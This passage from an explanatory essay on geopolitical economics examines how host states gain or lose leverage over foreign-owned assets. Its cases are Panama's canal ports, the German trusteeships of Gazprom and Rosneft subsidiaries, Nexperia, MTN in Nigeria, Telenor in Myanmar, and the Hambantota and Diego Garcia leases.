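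That same day, Trump said in California that China had been "nibbling at the edges" of the canal and had left when Washington insisted, according to Newsroom Panama's *As for Chinese Influence Over the Panama Canal, Trump insists he Eliminated* (2026).

### Whose leverage it was

Panama calls the annulment "genuinely Panamanian", and the claim has some basis. Panamanians had complained about the concession's terms for years, and the court was deciding a question of domestic law. Beijing says Panama was "bowing to hegemony", and the timing favors Beijing's version. The concession had stood for 28 years until Trump threatened to take the canal, and the comptroller announced the audit on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office.

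Panama could have used the audit to demand a higher payment from CK Hutchison, or asked Washington for something in return before removing the company, but there is little sign that it got either. Once the court had ruled, Panama had nothing left to threaten the company with. It received diplomatic support, including an American warning that Chinese shipping lines might face penalties over the detentions, but it needed that support only because it had done what Washington wanted. Its main gain was probably that Trump had less reason to carry out his threat, which may have mattered a good deal to a small country without an army.

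In this dispute, other countries mostly had leverage over Panama. The United States could threaten the canal, China could punish the ship registry, and Panama was largely left to choose which of them to displease. Torrijos had been in a better position in the 1970s, when he faced one great power that wanted to keep using a canal only a friendly Panama could make safe.

Panama may get better terms in the next round of bargaining, because it again has port contracts to award. Maersk wants to run the ports permanently and has asked the government for a tender date, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Maersk ratifica su interés de operar de forma permanente los puertos* (2026). The interim contracts run out in the second half of 2027. The canal authority expects to award two new container terminals around the middle of that year, according to Marine Link's *Panama Canal to Name Terminal Bidders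 as Expansion Plans Advance* (2026), and existing capacity is tight. But IISD's *Panama Faces USD 2 Billion Claim After Supreme Court Annuls Strategic Port* (2026) argues that the case shows investors how fragile a long concession can be when great powers compete over the site. Bidders who agree will offer Panama less or ask for stronger guarantees.

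## Taking control of foreign-owned companies: refineries, gas, chips and telephone networks

Egypt could run the Suez Canal without the old company, but a host state that takes over a foreign company's local subsidiary may still depend on the parent company. Whether the host gains from the takeover then depends largely on how long it needs to replace the parent.

Suppose a foreign-owned factory pays the host 30 a year in taxes. If the host seizes it, the parent stops sending parts, and the factory loses 60 a year until the host finds another supplier. After that it earns 70 a year. If the search takes two years, the host makes 440 over ten years, compared with 300 from taxes:

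8 × 70 − 2 × 60 = 440

If the search takes five years, the host makes only 50. Seizure is no longer worthwhile once the search takes a little over three years, or even less time if the host has to pay compensation or the home state retaliates.

### Germany takes over Gazprom's subsidiary

A government can use a trusteeship to control a company without owning it. It appoints a trustee, who votes the owner's shares and chooses the managers. The owner keeps legal title to the shares, so the government doesn't have to buy them and can hand back control later.

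In 2022 Germany took control of Gazprom Germania, a Gazprom subsidiary that sold Russian gas to German customers and ran the country's largest gas storage site, at Rehden. Gazprom had let Rehden run nearly empty by the time Russia invaded Ukraine. At the end of March, Gazprom transferred the subsidiary to a little-known Russian firm, which ordered it to be liquidated. The purchase needed the German government's approval, which the buyer had not obtained. On 4 April the economy ministry used the Foreign Trade and Payments Act to appoint Germany's energy network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, as the company's trustee.

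Russia replied in May by forbidding its companies to deal with Gazprom Germania. The company lost much of its gas and had to buy about 10 million cubic meters a day elsewhere, at crisis prices, to supply its customers. People in the German gas industry put the extra cost at about €5 billion a year.

Because the company bought and resold gas, Germany could replace the parent by spending money. A state bank lent the company nearly €10 billion in June. In November the government wrote Gazprom's capital down to zero and put in its own, which made Germany the sole owner. The European Commission approved about €6.3 billion of new equity. The trusteeship ended on 15 December, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management*. The company is now called SEFE, short for Securing Energy for Europe.

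SEFE also inherited supply commitments that it could no longer meet with Russian gas. GAIL, an Indian state company, claimed up to $1.8 billion for missed deliveries and settled for $285 million in early 2025. Germany now plans to privatize SEFE. ntv's *Privatisierung ehemaliger Gazprom-Tochter könnte Milliarden bringen* (2026) reported in October that a sale could bring in billions, but that it is unclear who is entitled to the money.

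### Rosneft's refineries

East Germany built the Schwedt refinery, northeast of Berlin, to process Soviet oil from the Druzhba pipeline. The refinery still supplies most of Berlin's fuel. Two German subsidiaries of Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, hold 54 percent of Schwedt and smaller stakes in two refineries in southern Germany.

On 16 September 2022 the German government used section 17 of the Energy Security Act to make the Bundesnetzagentur trustee of Rosneft's two German subsidiaries. Section 17 allows a trusteeship for six months at a time. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* explains that business partners were abandoning the two companies because of their ties to Russia. A trusteeship suited this problem because a bank or supplier that would not deal with Rosneft might still deal with a German regulator.

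Rosneft sued, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order in March 2023. *Rettung der Raffinerie PCK in Schwedt* (Görke, Wissler and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the Left party, quotes the court's warning that a trusteeship could have the effect of an expropriation if it lasted long enough. Germany would then probably owe Rosneft compensation.

Russia's clearest countermeasure came in April 2023, when President Putin put the Russian power stations of Germany's Uniper and Finland's Fortum under temporary state control. Like Germany, Russia took over management but left the owners their shares.

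### Replacing the crude

The Schwedt refinery stopped taking Russian oil at the end of 2022. Its main new supply comes by ship to Rostock and then through a pipeline that can carry up to 7 million tonnes a year. The refinery can process about 11.5 million tonnes a year, according to the German government's answer to parliament, *Versorgung der Raffinerie PCK in Schwedt mit Rohöl über Ostseehäfen* (Bundesregierung, 2026). In 2025 about 60 percent of its crude came through Rostock, 20 percent through the Polish port of Gdańsk, and 20 percent from Kazakhstan through the Druzhba pipeline, according to ACE (2026), a German motorists' association.

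The Schwedt refinery used just under 70 percent of its capacity in 2024 and just over 80 percent in 2025. Even at the higher rate it was barely profitable, according to OSW's *Germany* (2025), and its works council said it was losing money. The type of oil is also a problem, because the refinery's equipment suits Russian Urals crude (Aris, *Berlin's Kazakh oil fiction is ending and the numbers don't add up*, 2026).

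The Kazakh oil had to cross Russia, and Russia stopped it on 1 May 2026. Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak cited "technical possibilities", according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Russia to stop Kazakh oil flows to German PCK refinery via Druzhba* (2026). Kazakhstan's energy minister attributed the stoppage to recent attacks on Russian infrastructure, Defence24 reported. It is unclear whether Russia was retaliating. OSW had predicted that Russia might find a pretext to stop this oil if Germany expropriated Rosneft. Germany had not done so, but two months earlier it had tightened its control over Rosneft's subsidiaries.

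Gdańsk was the obvious alternative, but Poland's pipeline operator offered to carry crude only for Schwedt's non-Russian shareholders. Rosneft's ownership therefore remained an obstacle even though Rosneft no longer had any management role. By late August, Polish deliveries had fully replaced the Kazakh crude and the refinery was running at about 80 percent of capacity, according to Interfax's *Germany's PCK Schwedt refinery fully replaces Kazakh crude with supplies from Poland* (2026). Germany thus took just under four months to replace a fifth of the refinery's oil.

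### American sanctions reach a German-run company

In October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft. The sanctions also applied to the two German subsidiaries because Rosneft still owned them, although a German agency had run them for three years. The United States exempted the subsidiaries until 29 April 2026.

According to OSW's *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft's German assets from US sanctions* (2026), this deadline reportedly led some contractors to refuse to sign agreements running past April, which was a problem because refineries order crude weeks ahead. Schwedt was said to be at risk of insolvency. Germany rushed a new law through parliament in a month and used it on 27 February to put the subsidiaries under an open-ended trusteeship tied to the EU's sanctions on Russia. The German government had reportedly received assurances that this would satisfy Washington.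 On 5 March the United States made the exemption indefinite.

Germany could direct the managers, but it still needed a favor from Washington because Rosneft held the shares. Rosneft has repeatedly promised to sell them, which would solve this, but by September 2025 OSW had concluded that the company was stalling. Rosneft probably loses little by waiting, since sanctions would make it hard to collect the proceeds.

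Germany has avoided expropriation because it fears compensation claims of several billion euros and reprisals against German companies in Russia. Michael Kellner, a state secretary at the economy ministry during the first years of the trusteeship, now says that in hindsight Germany should have expropriated Rosneft at once, according to MOZ's *PCK Erdölraffinerie Schwedt*.

Rosneft filed a new suit against the open-ended trusteeship in March 2026. The case is on hold, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026). A plan to enlarge the Rostock pipeline waited three years for European Commission approval and stalled in July. In late November, the unsettled ownership was still holding back investment, according to MOZ's *PCK in Schwedt*. The trusteeship has kept the refineries open but has prepared them poorly for the future.

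### The Netherlands takes control of Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen, makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. A modern car contains hundreds of them. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, has owned Nexperia since 2019. Nexperia makes the chips on silicon wafers, mostly in Hamburg and near Manchester. It sends about 70 percent of these wafers to its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cuts them up and packages the chips.

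On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. For a year, Nexperia would need his permission to move equipment, technology or staff. He said he feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, was stripping the European business.

Nexperia's European managers went to court the next day. They alleged that Zhang had made the company order $200 million of wafers from another of his firms when it needed at most $80 million. The Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, suspended Zhang and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a custodian. This worked much like the German trusteeships, but its legal basis was suspected mismanagement and it did not depend on the minister's order.

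The United States also had an influence. In June, American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to escape the trade restrictions on Wingtech. On 29 September, Washington extended those restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted firm. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

### China stops the chips

On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese plant and its subcontractors from exporting finished chips. The Dutch now controlled the headquarters, the patents and the wafers, but they could not package most of the chips anywhere else at short notice. Other manufacturers sell similar parts, but a carmaker has to test a new chip before using it in a brake or an airbag. Testing usually takes months, and many carmakers had only a few weeks' stock.

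Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and reduced output in the United States and Canada. Bosch cut working hours at a German plant. Honda later expected the shortage to cost it about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion), far more than the missing parts were worth.

The Dutch side could respond by withholding wafers. In late October Nexperia stopped sending them to Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid for them. But the plant had stocks, could look for Chinese wafers, and went on selling inside China. Europe's chip supplies were running out faster than the plant's wafers.

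The blockade eased through talks between the United States and China, not through Dutch action. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, the United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year, and China began to exempt chips for civilian use from its export ban. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. He called this a gesture of goodwill and later said he would do the same again. China came out of the confrontation better, because it kept part of its export ban while the Netherlands suspended its order without getting a lasting guarantee of supply.

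The court's measures at Nexperia stayed in force after the minister backed down, and in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. By mid-November 2026, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 percent of their value that year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. China could use chip supplies to force the Dutch government to back down, but it has not been able to get Nexperia back for Wingtech.

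### Two courts, one company

The dispute has since moved to courts in both countries. EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026) reports that Wingtech is claiming about €1 billion in Guangdong and that Nexperia is seeking damages from Wingtech and Zhang in the Netherlands. In late August a Dongguan court froze about 2.14 billion yuan ($300 million) of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia said its daily business would not suffer.

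On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's management and ordered it to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Wingtech may be right in practice, because each court can enforce its orders mainly against property in its own country.

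The officials appointed by the Dutch court are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. The officials deny planning to divide the company, but Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported Wingtech's claim that they proposed separating the Chinese operations. A separate European company would need to package its chips outside China. Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines could do more of this work, so the Dutch side's bargaining position may improve with time, as Gazprom's did once it could build pipelines around Ukraine.

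### Nigeria fines MTN

Nigeria got money out of a foreign-owned company without taking control of it. MTN, a South African group, had more than 60 million mobile customers in Nigeria in 2015 and earned over a third of its revenue there. The telecoms regulator had ordered all operators to disconnect SIM cards whose users had not registered properly, because kidnappers and the Islamist group Boko Haram were using anonymous phones. MTN missed the deadline for 5.2 million lines. The rules set a penalty of 200,000 naira per line:

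5.2 million × 200,000 = 1.04 trillion naira

At the official exchange rate the fine was $5.2 billion, more than the whole MTN group earned in two typical years. The chief executive resigned within weeks. In December the regulator cut the fine by a quarter, to 780 billion naira. MTN sued anyway, arguing that the regulator had no power to impose the fine, and hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to negotiate. In February 2016 MTN dropped the suit and paid 50 billion naira as a sign of good faith.

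They settled in June for 330 billion naira over three years, a little under a third of the original fine. MTN also apologized to the Nigerian government and people and promised to list its Nigerian subsidiary on the local stock exchange, which it did in May 2019. In 2021 it sold some of its shares in the subsidiary to the public. The listing may prove more valuable to Nigeria than the fine, because it let Nigerian investors share in the profits of one of the country's largest companies.

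The settlement was worth about $1.7 billion when the two sides signed it, but Nigeria let its currency fall less than two weeks later. The naira soon traded at about 305 to the dollar, which reduced the 280 billion naira MTN still owed to $0.9 billion and its total bill to about $1.2 billion.

Nigeria had good reasons to settle. Collecting the full fine could have crippled a network that tens of millions of Nigerians used, at a time when low oil prices were already driving investors away. MTN could also have stopped spending on new towers, though it could not remove the ones it had already built. South Africa's government did little that would have hurt Nigeria.

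More demands followed, much as the theory of the obsolescing bargain predicts. In 2018 Nigeria's central bank told MTN and its banks to bring back $8.1 billion that they had allegedly sent abroad improperly, and the attorney general claimed $2 billion in taxes. MTN settled the central bank's claim for about $53 million, less than 1 percent of the original demand, and the attorney general dropped the tax claim in January 2020. These claims probably had a weaker legal basis than the fine, and MTN may also have learned by then that Nigeria would accept much less than it first demanded.

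### Telenor leaves Myanmar

Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million mobile customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The army ordered operators to shut off the internet, block websites and hand over customers' records. It also pressed them to activate equipment that would let the authorities listen to calls directly. Telenor said activating it would conflict with European sanctions. In May it wrote off the business, a loss of 6.5 billion kroner (about $780 million), and in July it agreed to sell it to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million.

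The sale still needed the army's approval. The army barred senior telecoms executives from leaving the country without permission and withheld its approval until M1 took on a local partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, a company with ties to the military. The partner received 80 percent of the business, and the sale closed on 25 March 2022. Myanmar's army thus got a network controlled by a friendly company without formally seizing it or paying for it.

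Telenor kept very little that the army needed. The towers, the customer records and the employees who knew how to run the network were all in Myanmar. Activists wanted Telenor to delete the records before it left, but the army could have punished the staff for it.

The strongest response came from Norway and was directed at Telenor. In September 2026 Norwegian police made the company a formal suspect in aiding crimes against humanity because its subsidiary allegedly gave customer data to the army. This step precedes any indictment. B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026) reports that Telenor denies liability and says its employees risked prison, torture or death if they disobeyed. The same week, a Norwegian court agreed to hear a class action seeking at least 130 million kroner on behalf of at least 1,253 people, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*.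 A customer has also complained to a European watchdog that Norway failed to protect his data during the sale, but neither his complaint nor the Norwegian cases penalize Myanmar's army.

### What the parent could withhold

| Company | What the host controlled | What the parent kept | Who replied, and how | What the host ended up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazprom Germania | Customers and gas storage | The gas | Russia banned deliveries | Full ownership, after spending billions |
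| Rosneft's German subsidiaries | Votes in three refineries | Legal ownership | Russia took control of Uniper's power stations | Working refineries with an unwanted owner |
| Nexperia | Headquarters, patents, European wafer plants | Packaging in Dongguan | China blocked exports of finished chips | Managers free of Wingtech, but little control over the Chinese plant |
| MTN Nigeria | The license and the penalty | Money and skills for new investment | MTN sued, then negotiated | 330 billion naira, an apology and a stock listing |
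| Telenor Myanmar | Staff, customer data and approval of the buyer | Almost nothing | Norwegian police and former customers pursued Telenor | A network under friendly control |

The missing part did the most damage where the host's customers could not wait for a substitute. When Russia cut off Germany's gas, Germany could buy other gas the same day, though at a painful price. In the first week of the Dutch dispute, carmakers could not have bought a tested replacement chip at any price.

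Russia and China also retaliated, while South Africa and Norway largely left the host governments alone. Russia and China are more powerful, but their companies also depended on supplies or factories at home, which their governments could cut off. South Africa and Norway had no comparable way to stop a mobile network in Lagos or Yangon. With so few cases, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the home state's power and how much from where the company did its work.

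Nigeria's approach spared the government from having to run the network. MTN went on managing it, buying the equipment and paying its taxes. But a host that wants a company to stay can take only what the company can afford, and Nigeria had to give up two-thirds of its fine to keep MTN investing.

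## Judging a long lease: Hambantota and Diego Garcia

Nigeria could keep making new demands on MTN because it controlled the company's license and its regulators decided what counted as a breach. A long lease is supposed to prevent this. The owner pays for the host's promise not to change the terms for decades, so the host has to get most of what it wants before it signs.

Adding years to a lease raises its price less than one might expect. In the air-base example, a rent of 100 a year for 50 years is worth about 1,826 today at 5 percent interest, and the same rent for 99 years is worth about 1,984. The extra 49 years would add less than 9 percent to a lump-sum price, yet the host would give up half a century in which it could have asked for more. (At 2 percent interest they would add about 37 percent.)

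The payment schedule affects which side bears more risk in a dispute. If the host breaks the lease, an owner that pays yearly can stop paying, but the host keeps a lump sum it has already received unless a tribunal makes it pay compensation. Yearly rent also needs to rise with prices, since 2 percent annual inflation halves the real value of a fixed rent in 35 years.

A host's leverage also depends on who may end the lease and on what grounds. Uzbekistan could end the American stay at K2 with 180 days' notice for any reason, so it could threaten to do so at any time. A host that may end a lease only after a breach has to wait for the owner to commit one. It can still keep some leverage by requiring its consent for particular uses, such as visits by warships, because the owner must then come back and ask. An independent tribunal makes it harder for the host to invent a breach and for the owner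 to ignore a real one.

A lease mostly gives a government more to lose by taking a site back. It cannot physically stop the government from doing so, as Panama showed with its canal ports.

Two 99-year leases show how much these terms can differ. In 2017 Sri Lanka leased the port of Hambantota to China Merchants Port, a state-controlled Chinese company. In 2025 Mauritius agreed by treaty to lease Britain the island of Diego Garcia, which has an important American base, but the treaty is not yet in force. Most of the terms below come from China Merchants Port's stock exchange filing, *Potential Discloseable Transaction Concession Agreement in Relation to Hambantota Port, Sri Lanka* (2017), and from the treaty, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2025). The Hambantota entries on military use and disputes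 come from a March 2017 draft.

| | Hambantota | Diego Garcia |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 99 years | 99 years, plus 40 if both agree |
| Payment | $974 million, all within about six months | £165 million a year for three years, then £120 million, rising with prices from year 14 |
| When the host may end it early | After a material breach or certain events beyond the parties' control | If Britain fails to pay, or after an armed attack or threat by Britain, or an attack from the base, on Mauritius |
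| Uses the host can refuse | Any military activity | Almost none on Diego Garcia itself |
| Disputes | Arbitration in Sri Lanka | Negotiation, with arbitration only over termination |

### Who wanted a port at Hambantota

Hambantota lies on Sri Lanka's south coast, within ten nautical miles of the main shipping route between Asia and Europe. It was one of the country's poorest districts and the political home of Mahinda Rajapaksa, who became president in 2005. Moramudali and Panduwawala (2022), in *Evolution of Chinese Lending to Sri Lanka Since the mid-2000s*, trace the port to a 2003 feasibility study funded by Canada's aid agency. A Danish firm made similar recommendations in 2006, but Sri Lanka could not find a partner. China Harbour, a construction company that was rebuilding the local fishing port after the 2004 tsunami, then lobbied Chinese lenders to finance the project.

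The Export-Import Bank of China lent Sri Lanka $307 million in October 2007, at a floating rate of about 6 percent. A year later the bank said its own costs had risen and offered a choice between a fixed 6.3 percent and a higher floating rate. Sri Lanka's finance ministry chose the fixed rate, saying it had no other way to pay for such a large project. World interest rates then collapsed, and the floating rate would have been about 3 percent in 2009.

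Most of the later loans had an interest rate of 2 percent, and the bank eventually paid out about $1.275 billion. The Danish study had advised Sri Lanka to earn money from bulk cargo before building a container port, but Rajapaksa's government started on the container port immediately. In 2016 the port took in about 2 billion rupees and lost nearly 11 billion, mostly because of interest costs and the falling rupee.

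### From a 35-year plan to a 99-year lease

In 2014 Rajapaksa's government asked the bank for easier terms and agreed in outline that two Chinese companies would run the container terminal for 35 years. He lost the election in January 2015, and his successors, who had campaigned against his Chinese projects, dropped the plan.

Sri Lanka soon ran short of dollars. It turned to the International Monetary Fund in 2016 and had $1.5 billion of bonds to repay in 2019. It failed to interest Indian and Japanese companies in the port, but two Chinese companies came forward. China Merchants Port leased the whole port for 99 years, although Sri Lanka had leased out terminals in Colombo, its main port, for only 35. The 2014 plan would have given away much less, but it would have added nothing to the treasury's reserves.

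The headline price was $1.12 billion, but Sri Lanka was sure to receive only $974 million. China Merchants Port paid that sum for 85 percent of the company that runs the port, and part of it went toward a 58 percent share in a second company that manages shared facilities such as the breakwater. It put the other $146 million into a bank account in its own name, to spend on port and marine projects that both sides agreed on. If they agreed on none within a year, it could take the money back.

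The $974 million went into Sri Lanka's foreign reserves. The treasury used the money in 2018 and 2019 for general foreign payments, including debts to other lenders. Sri Lanka still owed the Chinese bank that had financed the port's construction, and by 2020 was paying it more than $100 million a year.

### The debt-trap argument

Brahma Chellaney, an Indian strategist, popularized the term "debt-trap diplomacy" in early 2017, before Sri Lanka signed the final lease. In the story that spread afterwards, China lent Sri Lanka money for a port that could never pay for itself, waited for a default and then demanded the port. US Vice President Mike Pence repeated this story in 2018 and warned that Hambantota might become a Chinese naval base.

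In the Daily FT article *The Chinese 'Debt Trap' is a myth*, Deborah Brautigam and Meg Rithmire, two American scholars of China's overseas lending, reject the debt-trap story. Jones and Hameiri (2020) also reject it in *Debunking the Myth of 'Debt-trap Diplomacy'*, arguing that governments receiving Chinese money largely shape the projects themselves. They say Sri Lankan politicians wanted the port for domestic reasons and that Sri Lanka's financial crisis came mostly from its other borrowing.

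The loan records support the critics of the debt-trap story. Moramudali and Panduwawala obtained five of the loan agreements and found that none made the port collateral. A lender planning to seize the port would presumably have secured a legal right to it. The port loans accounted for 3.2 percent of Sri Lanka's foreign debt payments in 2016 and 2.4 percent in 2017. Sri Lanka did not default until April 2022, and the bank forgave none of the debt in return for the lease.

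Sri Lanka's ports authority kept up payments on the Hambantota loans with profits from Colombo, because Hambantota's own revenue could not cover them. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending, states that the authority could not service the loans, but this is true only of Hambantota's revenue. According to Counterpoint, even Muttukrishna Sarvananthan, a Sri Lankan economist who calls China's lending "quasi-predatory", agrees that the lease was neither a seizure nor a swap of debt for shares.

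The critics can overstate their case, however. Debt to China was part of the reason Sri Lanka needed dollars so badly. The port loans were small, but all Chinese loans accounted for about 25 percent of the government's foreign debt payments in 2016, slightly more than its international bonds. (This share is somewhat too high because the total leaves out domestic bonds held by foreigners.)

Hambantota looks most like a distress sale. Sri Lanka needed cash quickly and had only Chinese bidders, so its only alternative to selling was to keep a port that lost money every year. A seller in that position can expect poor terms from any buyer, whether or not the buyer's government planned the situation.

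### What Sri Lanka kept

Sri Lanka's ports authority kept 15 percent of the company that runs the port. China Merchants Port's *Update on Discloseable Transaction Concession Agreement in Relation to Hambantota Port* (2017) shows that the authority appoints two directors and the Chinese side appoints eleven. At least one of Sri Lanka's two must normally approve procurement decisions and deals with related companies. This gives some protection against the asset stripping that Dutch officials feared at Nexperia, but it does not let Sri Lanka run the port.

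Until December 2027 Sri Lanka may also ask to buy back up to 20 percent of the company, at no less than the original share price. Buying the full 20 percent would cost at least $229 million and leave China Merchants Port with 65 percent. Sri Lanka can buy the company out at market value after 70 years, or take majority control for one dollar after 80.

Sri Lanka also gave up some control over the price. For 15 years it may not allow a competing port within 100 kilometers, with a few exceptions. The Government of Sri Lanka (2017) also exempted the port company's profits from income tax for 25 years, so raising the tax rate during that time would not bring in more money from the port.

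Control over military use has proved more valuable. The March 2017 draft of the port deal banned military activity after concerns in India, Japan and the United States, according to The Sunday Times' *Hambantota port deal prohibits military activity*. The Maritime Executive's *Sri Lanka to Sell Hambantota Port to Chinese Operator* quoted the ports minister's promise that "no naval ship, including Chinese ones, can call at Hambantota without our permission".

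Sri Lanka had to use this power in August 2022, when China wanted to send the Yuan Wang 5, a ship that tracks satellites and missiles, to Hambantota. India objected. Sri Lanka had defaulted that spring and relied partly on about $4 billion of Indian help, but it also needed China's agreement to reduce its debts. It asked China to delay the visit, then let the ship dock for six days on condition that it did no research in Sri Lankan waters.

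In October 2023 another Chinese research ship, the Shi Yan 6, docked in Colombo after a similar delay. About two weeks earlier, the Export-Import Bank of China had reached a preliminary deal with Sri Lanka on $4.2 billion of debt. The timing is consistent with Sri Lanka trading port access for the debt deal, but doesn't prove it. Sri Lanka then barred all foreign research ships for 2024, and a ship that China had hoped to send there went to the Maldives instead.

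Sri Lanka could make these decisions because it kept control of its ports and waters after leasing Hambantota, and it would have had the same power if the tenant had been a company from another country. It mostly used that power to avoid angering either India or China. For example, it closed its ports to every country's research ships, which let it refuse the Chinese ones without appearing to single them out. It is hard to find a concession that Sri Lanka clearly won by using this power.

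### The legal claim to Diego Garcia

The Chagos islands, which include Diego Garcia, lie in the middle of the Indian Ocean. Britain governed them as part of its colony of Mauritius but separated them in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. Under a 1966 agreement, Britain let the United States use Diego Garcia for defense. It then removed as many as 2,000 people from the islands to make way for the base, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). Most ended up poor in Mauritius or the Seychelles. The United States paid no rent, but it secretly reduced what Britain owed for Polaris missiles by $14 million.

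Britain controlled the islands, so Mauritius could not restrict the base and could only challenge Britain's right to be there. In February 2019 the International Court of Justice advised, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain had unlawfully separated the islands from Mauritius and should give them up as quickly as possible. The UN General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 116 votes to 6. In 2021 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated the islands as belonging to Mauritius in its sea-boundary dispute with the Maldives.

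The court's opinion made it more awkward for Britain to stay without Mauritius's consent, though it was not binding and no one was going to evict the Americans. Other governments might stop treating Britain as the lawful authority over the islands' airspace, seas and radio frequencies. Prime Minister Keir Starmer argued that without a deal Britain could not stop China from setting up on the outer islands, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK hands sovereignty over Diego Garcia and Chagos Islands to Mauritius*. His critics thought he exaggerated the danger, partly because Britain does not accept the International Court's jurisdiction over disputes with Commonwealth countries such as Mauritius. But Conservative ministers had opened the talks in 2022, so the legal pressure evidently worried both main parties.

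### What the treaty would give Mauritius

Britain and Mauritius signed the treaty on 22 May 2025. Britain recognized Mauritius as sovereign over all the islands and agreed to pay it about £1.7 billion in rent over the first 13 years. Even the lower rent due later in that period, £120 million (about $159 million) a year, is more than twice what Kyrgyzstan got for Manas. Britain would also pay £40 million into a trust fund for Chagossians and £45 million a year for 25 years for development projects in Mauritius. The rent doesn't rise with inflation at first, so with 2 percent inflation the £120 million paid in year 13 would buy only what £95 million bought in the first year.

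In return, Mauritius would have almost no say over the base. British and American ships and aircraft could come and go without asking Mauritius. If they attacked another country from the island, Britain would only have to inform Mauritius "expeditiously". Mauritius could issue stamps and coins for Diego Garcia and register some births and deaths, but even its fishing rights there would need approval from a joint commission in which Britain would have a veto.

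The limits extend to the other islands. Mauritius would need Britain's agreement before letting another country's security forces stay on them. If Britain objected to a building project on security grounds and Mauritius still wanted to go ahead, the joint commission would decide, so Britain could block the project. Mauritius could refuse consent on a few matters, such as the use of radio frequencies outside Diego Garcia, and this may be its most useful remaining leverage. Lawfare's *A Based Deal*, which supports the treaty, describes Britain as "all but sovereign" on defense and security at Diego Garcia.

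Mauritius could hardly threaten to end the lease, because Britain largely controls whether the grounds for termination arise. The lease continues as long as Britain pays and nobody attacks Mauritius, even if the United States bombs another country from the island. Mauritius also could not take most other disputes to a court. Britain, however, could stop paying, which would allow Mauritius to end the lease.

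### Why the treaty has stalled

Chagossians had no seat in the negotiations. The treaty allows but does not require Mauritius to resettle them on the other islands. It excludes resettlement on Diego Garcia, where many of them were born. Two Chagossian women obtained a court order in London that delayed the signing by several hours. Other Chagossians, especially in Mauritius, supported the treaty as their best chance of returning. The Grenada Chronicle's *UK-Mauritius Chagos sovereignty deal stalls amid fears of further delays* (2026) describes mourners in Mauritius scattering sand from the islands in the tomb of an elder who had hoped to die at home.

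British opponents objected to giving up territory and paying to use it. The government valued the payments at £3.4 billion, while Conservatives said they would cost about £35 billion. The figures differ mainly because the higher one adds up a century of rising payments without discounting, which treats a pound in 2120 as worth the same as a pound today.

The decisive objection came from President Trump. His administration had welcomed the treaty in 2025, but in January 2026, during a quarrel over Greenland, he called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". Britain then refused to let American bombers use Diego Garcia against Iran, and later allowed only limited defensive missions. Under the treaty, Britain would keep this power to refuse rather than pass it to Mauritius.

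The British bill to implement the treaty ran out of time in May. In late August the government was asked whether it would reintroduce the bill. It answered on 7 September only that it would keep working with the United States and Mauritius to find a way forward, according to UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026). Later that month Trump called the treaty a "terrible deal" when he met the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the next day Defense Secretary Wes Streeting said Britain could not go ahead without American support. allAfrica's *L'offensive parlementaire contre l'accord avec le pays reportée à 2027* (2026) reported that a rival bill in the House of Lords, which would require a referendum among Chagossians before any transfer, has also been postponed to 2027.

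### The claim before and after signing

Timothy Walker, an analyst in South Africa, argues in the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) that Mauritius surrendered its leverage by accommodating American security interests. In his view, Mauritius has promised so often to keep the base open that it would now find it hard to threaten to close it.

This is partly right. The treaty is worded as a "full and final settlement" of all Mauritius's claims, so once it took effect, Mauritius would no longer be able to use the claim that led Britain to negotiate. But giving up a claim in exchange for sovereignty and rent is a reasonable use of it, particularly for a country that could never have closed the base. The treaty is also not in force, so Mauritius still has its claim, and its government has raised the possibility of going back to court.

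The larger difficulty is that the claim worked on Britain because Britain worried about the law, and the United States worries about it much less. Iceland had a similar problem when it threatened an American base to influence Britain. Washington also has leverage over this deal because the 1966 agreement provides that the islands will remain under British sovereignty. Britain would break that agreement by transferring them unless the United States agreed to change it.

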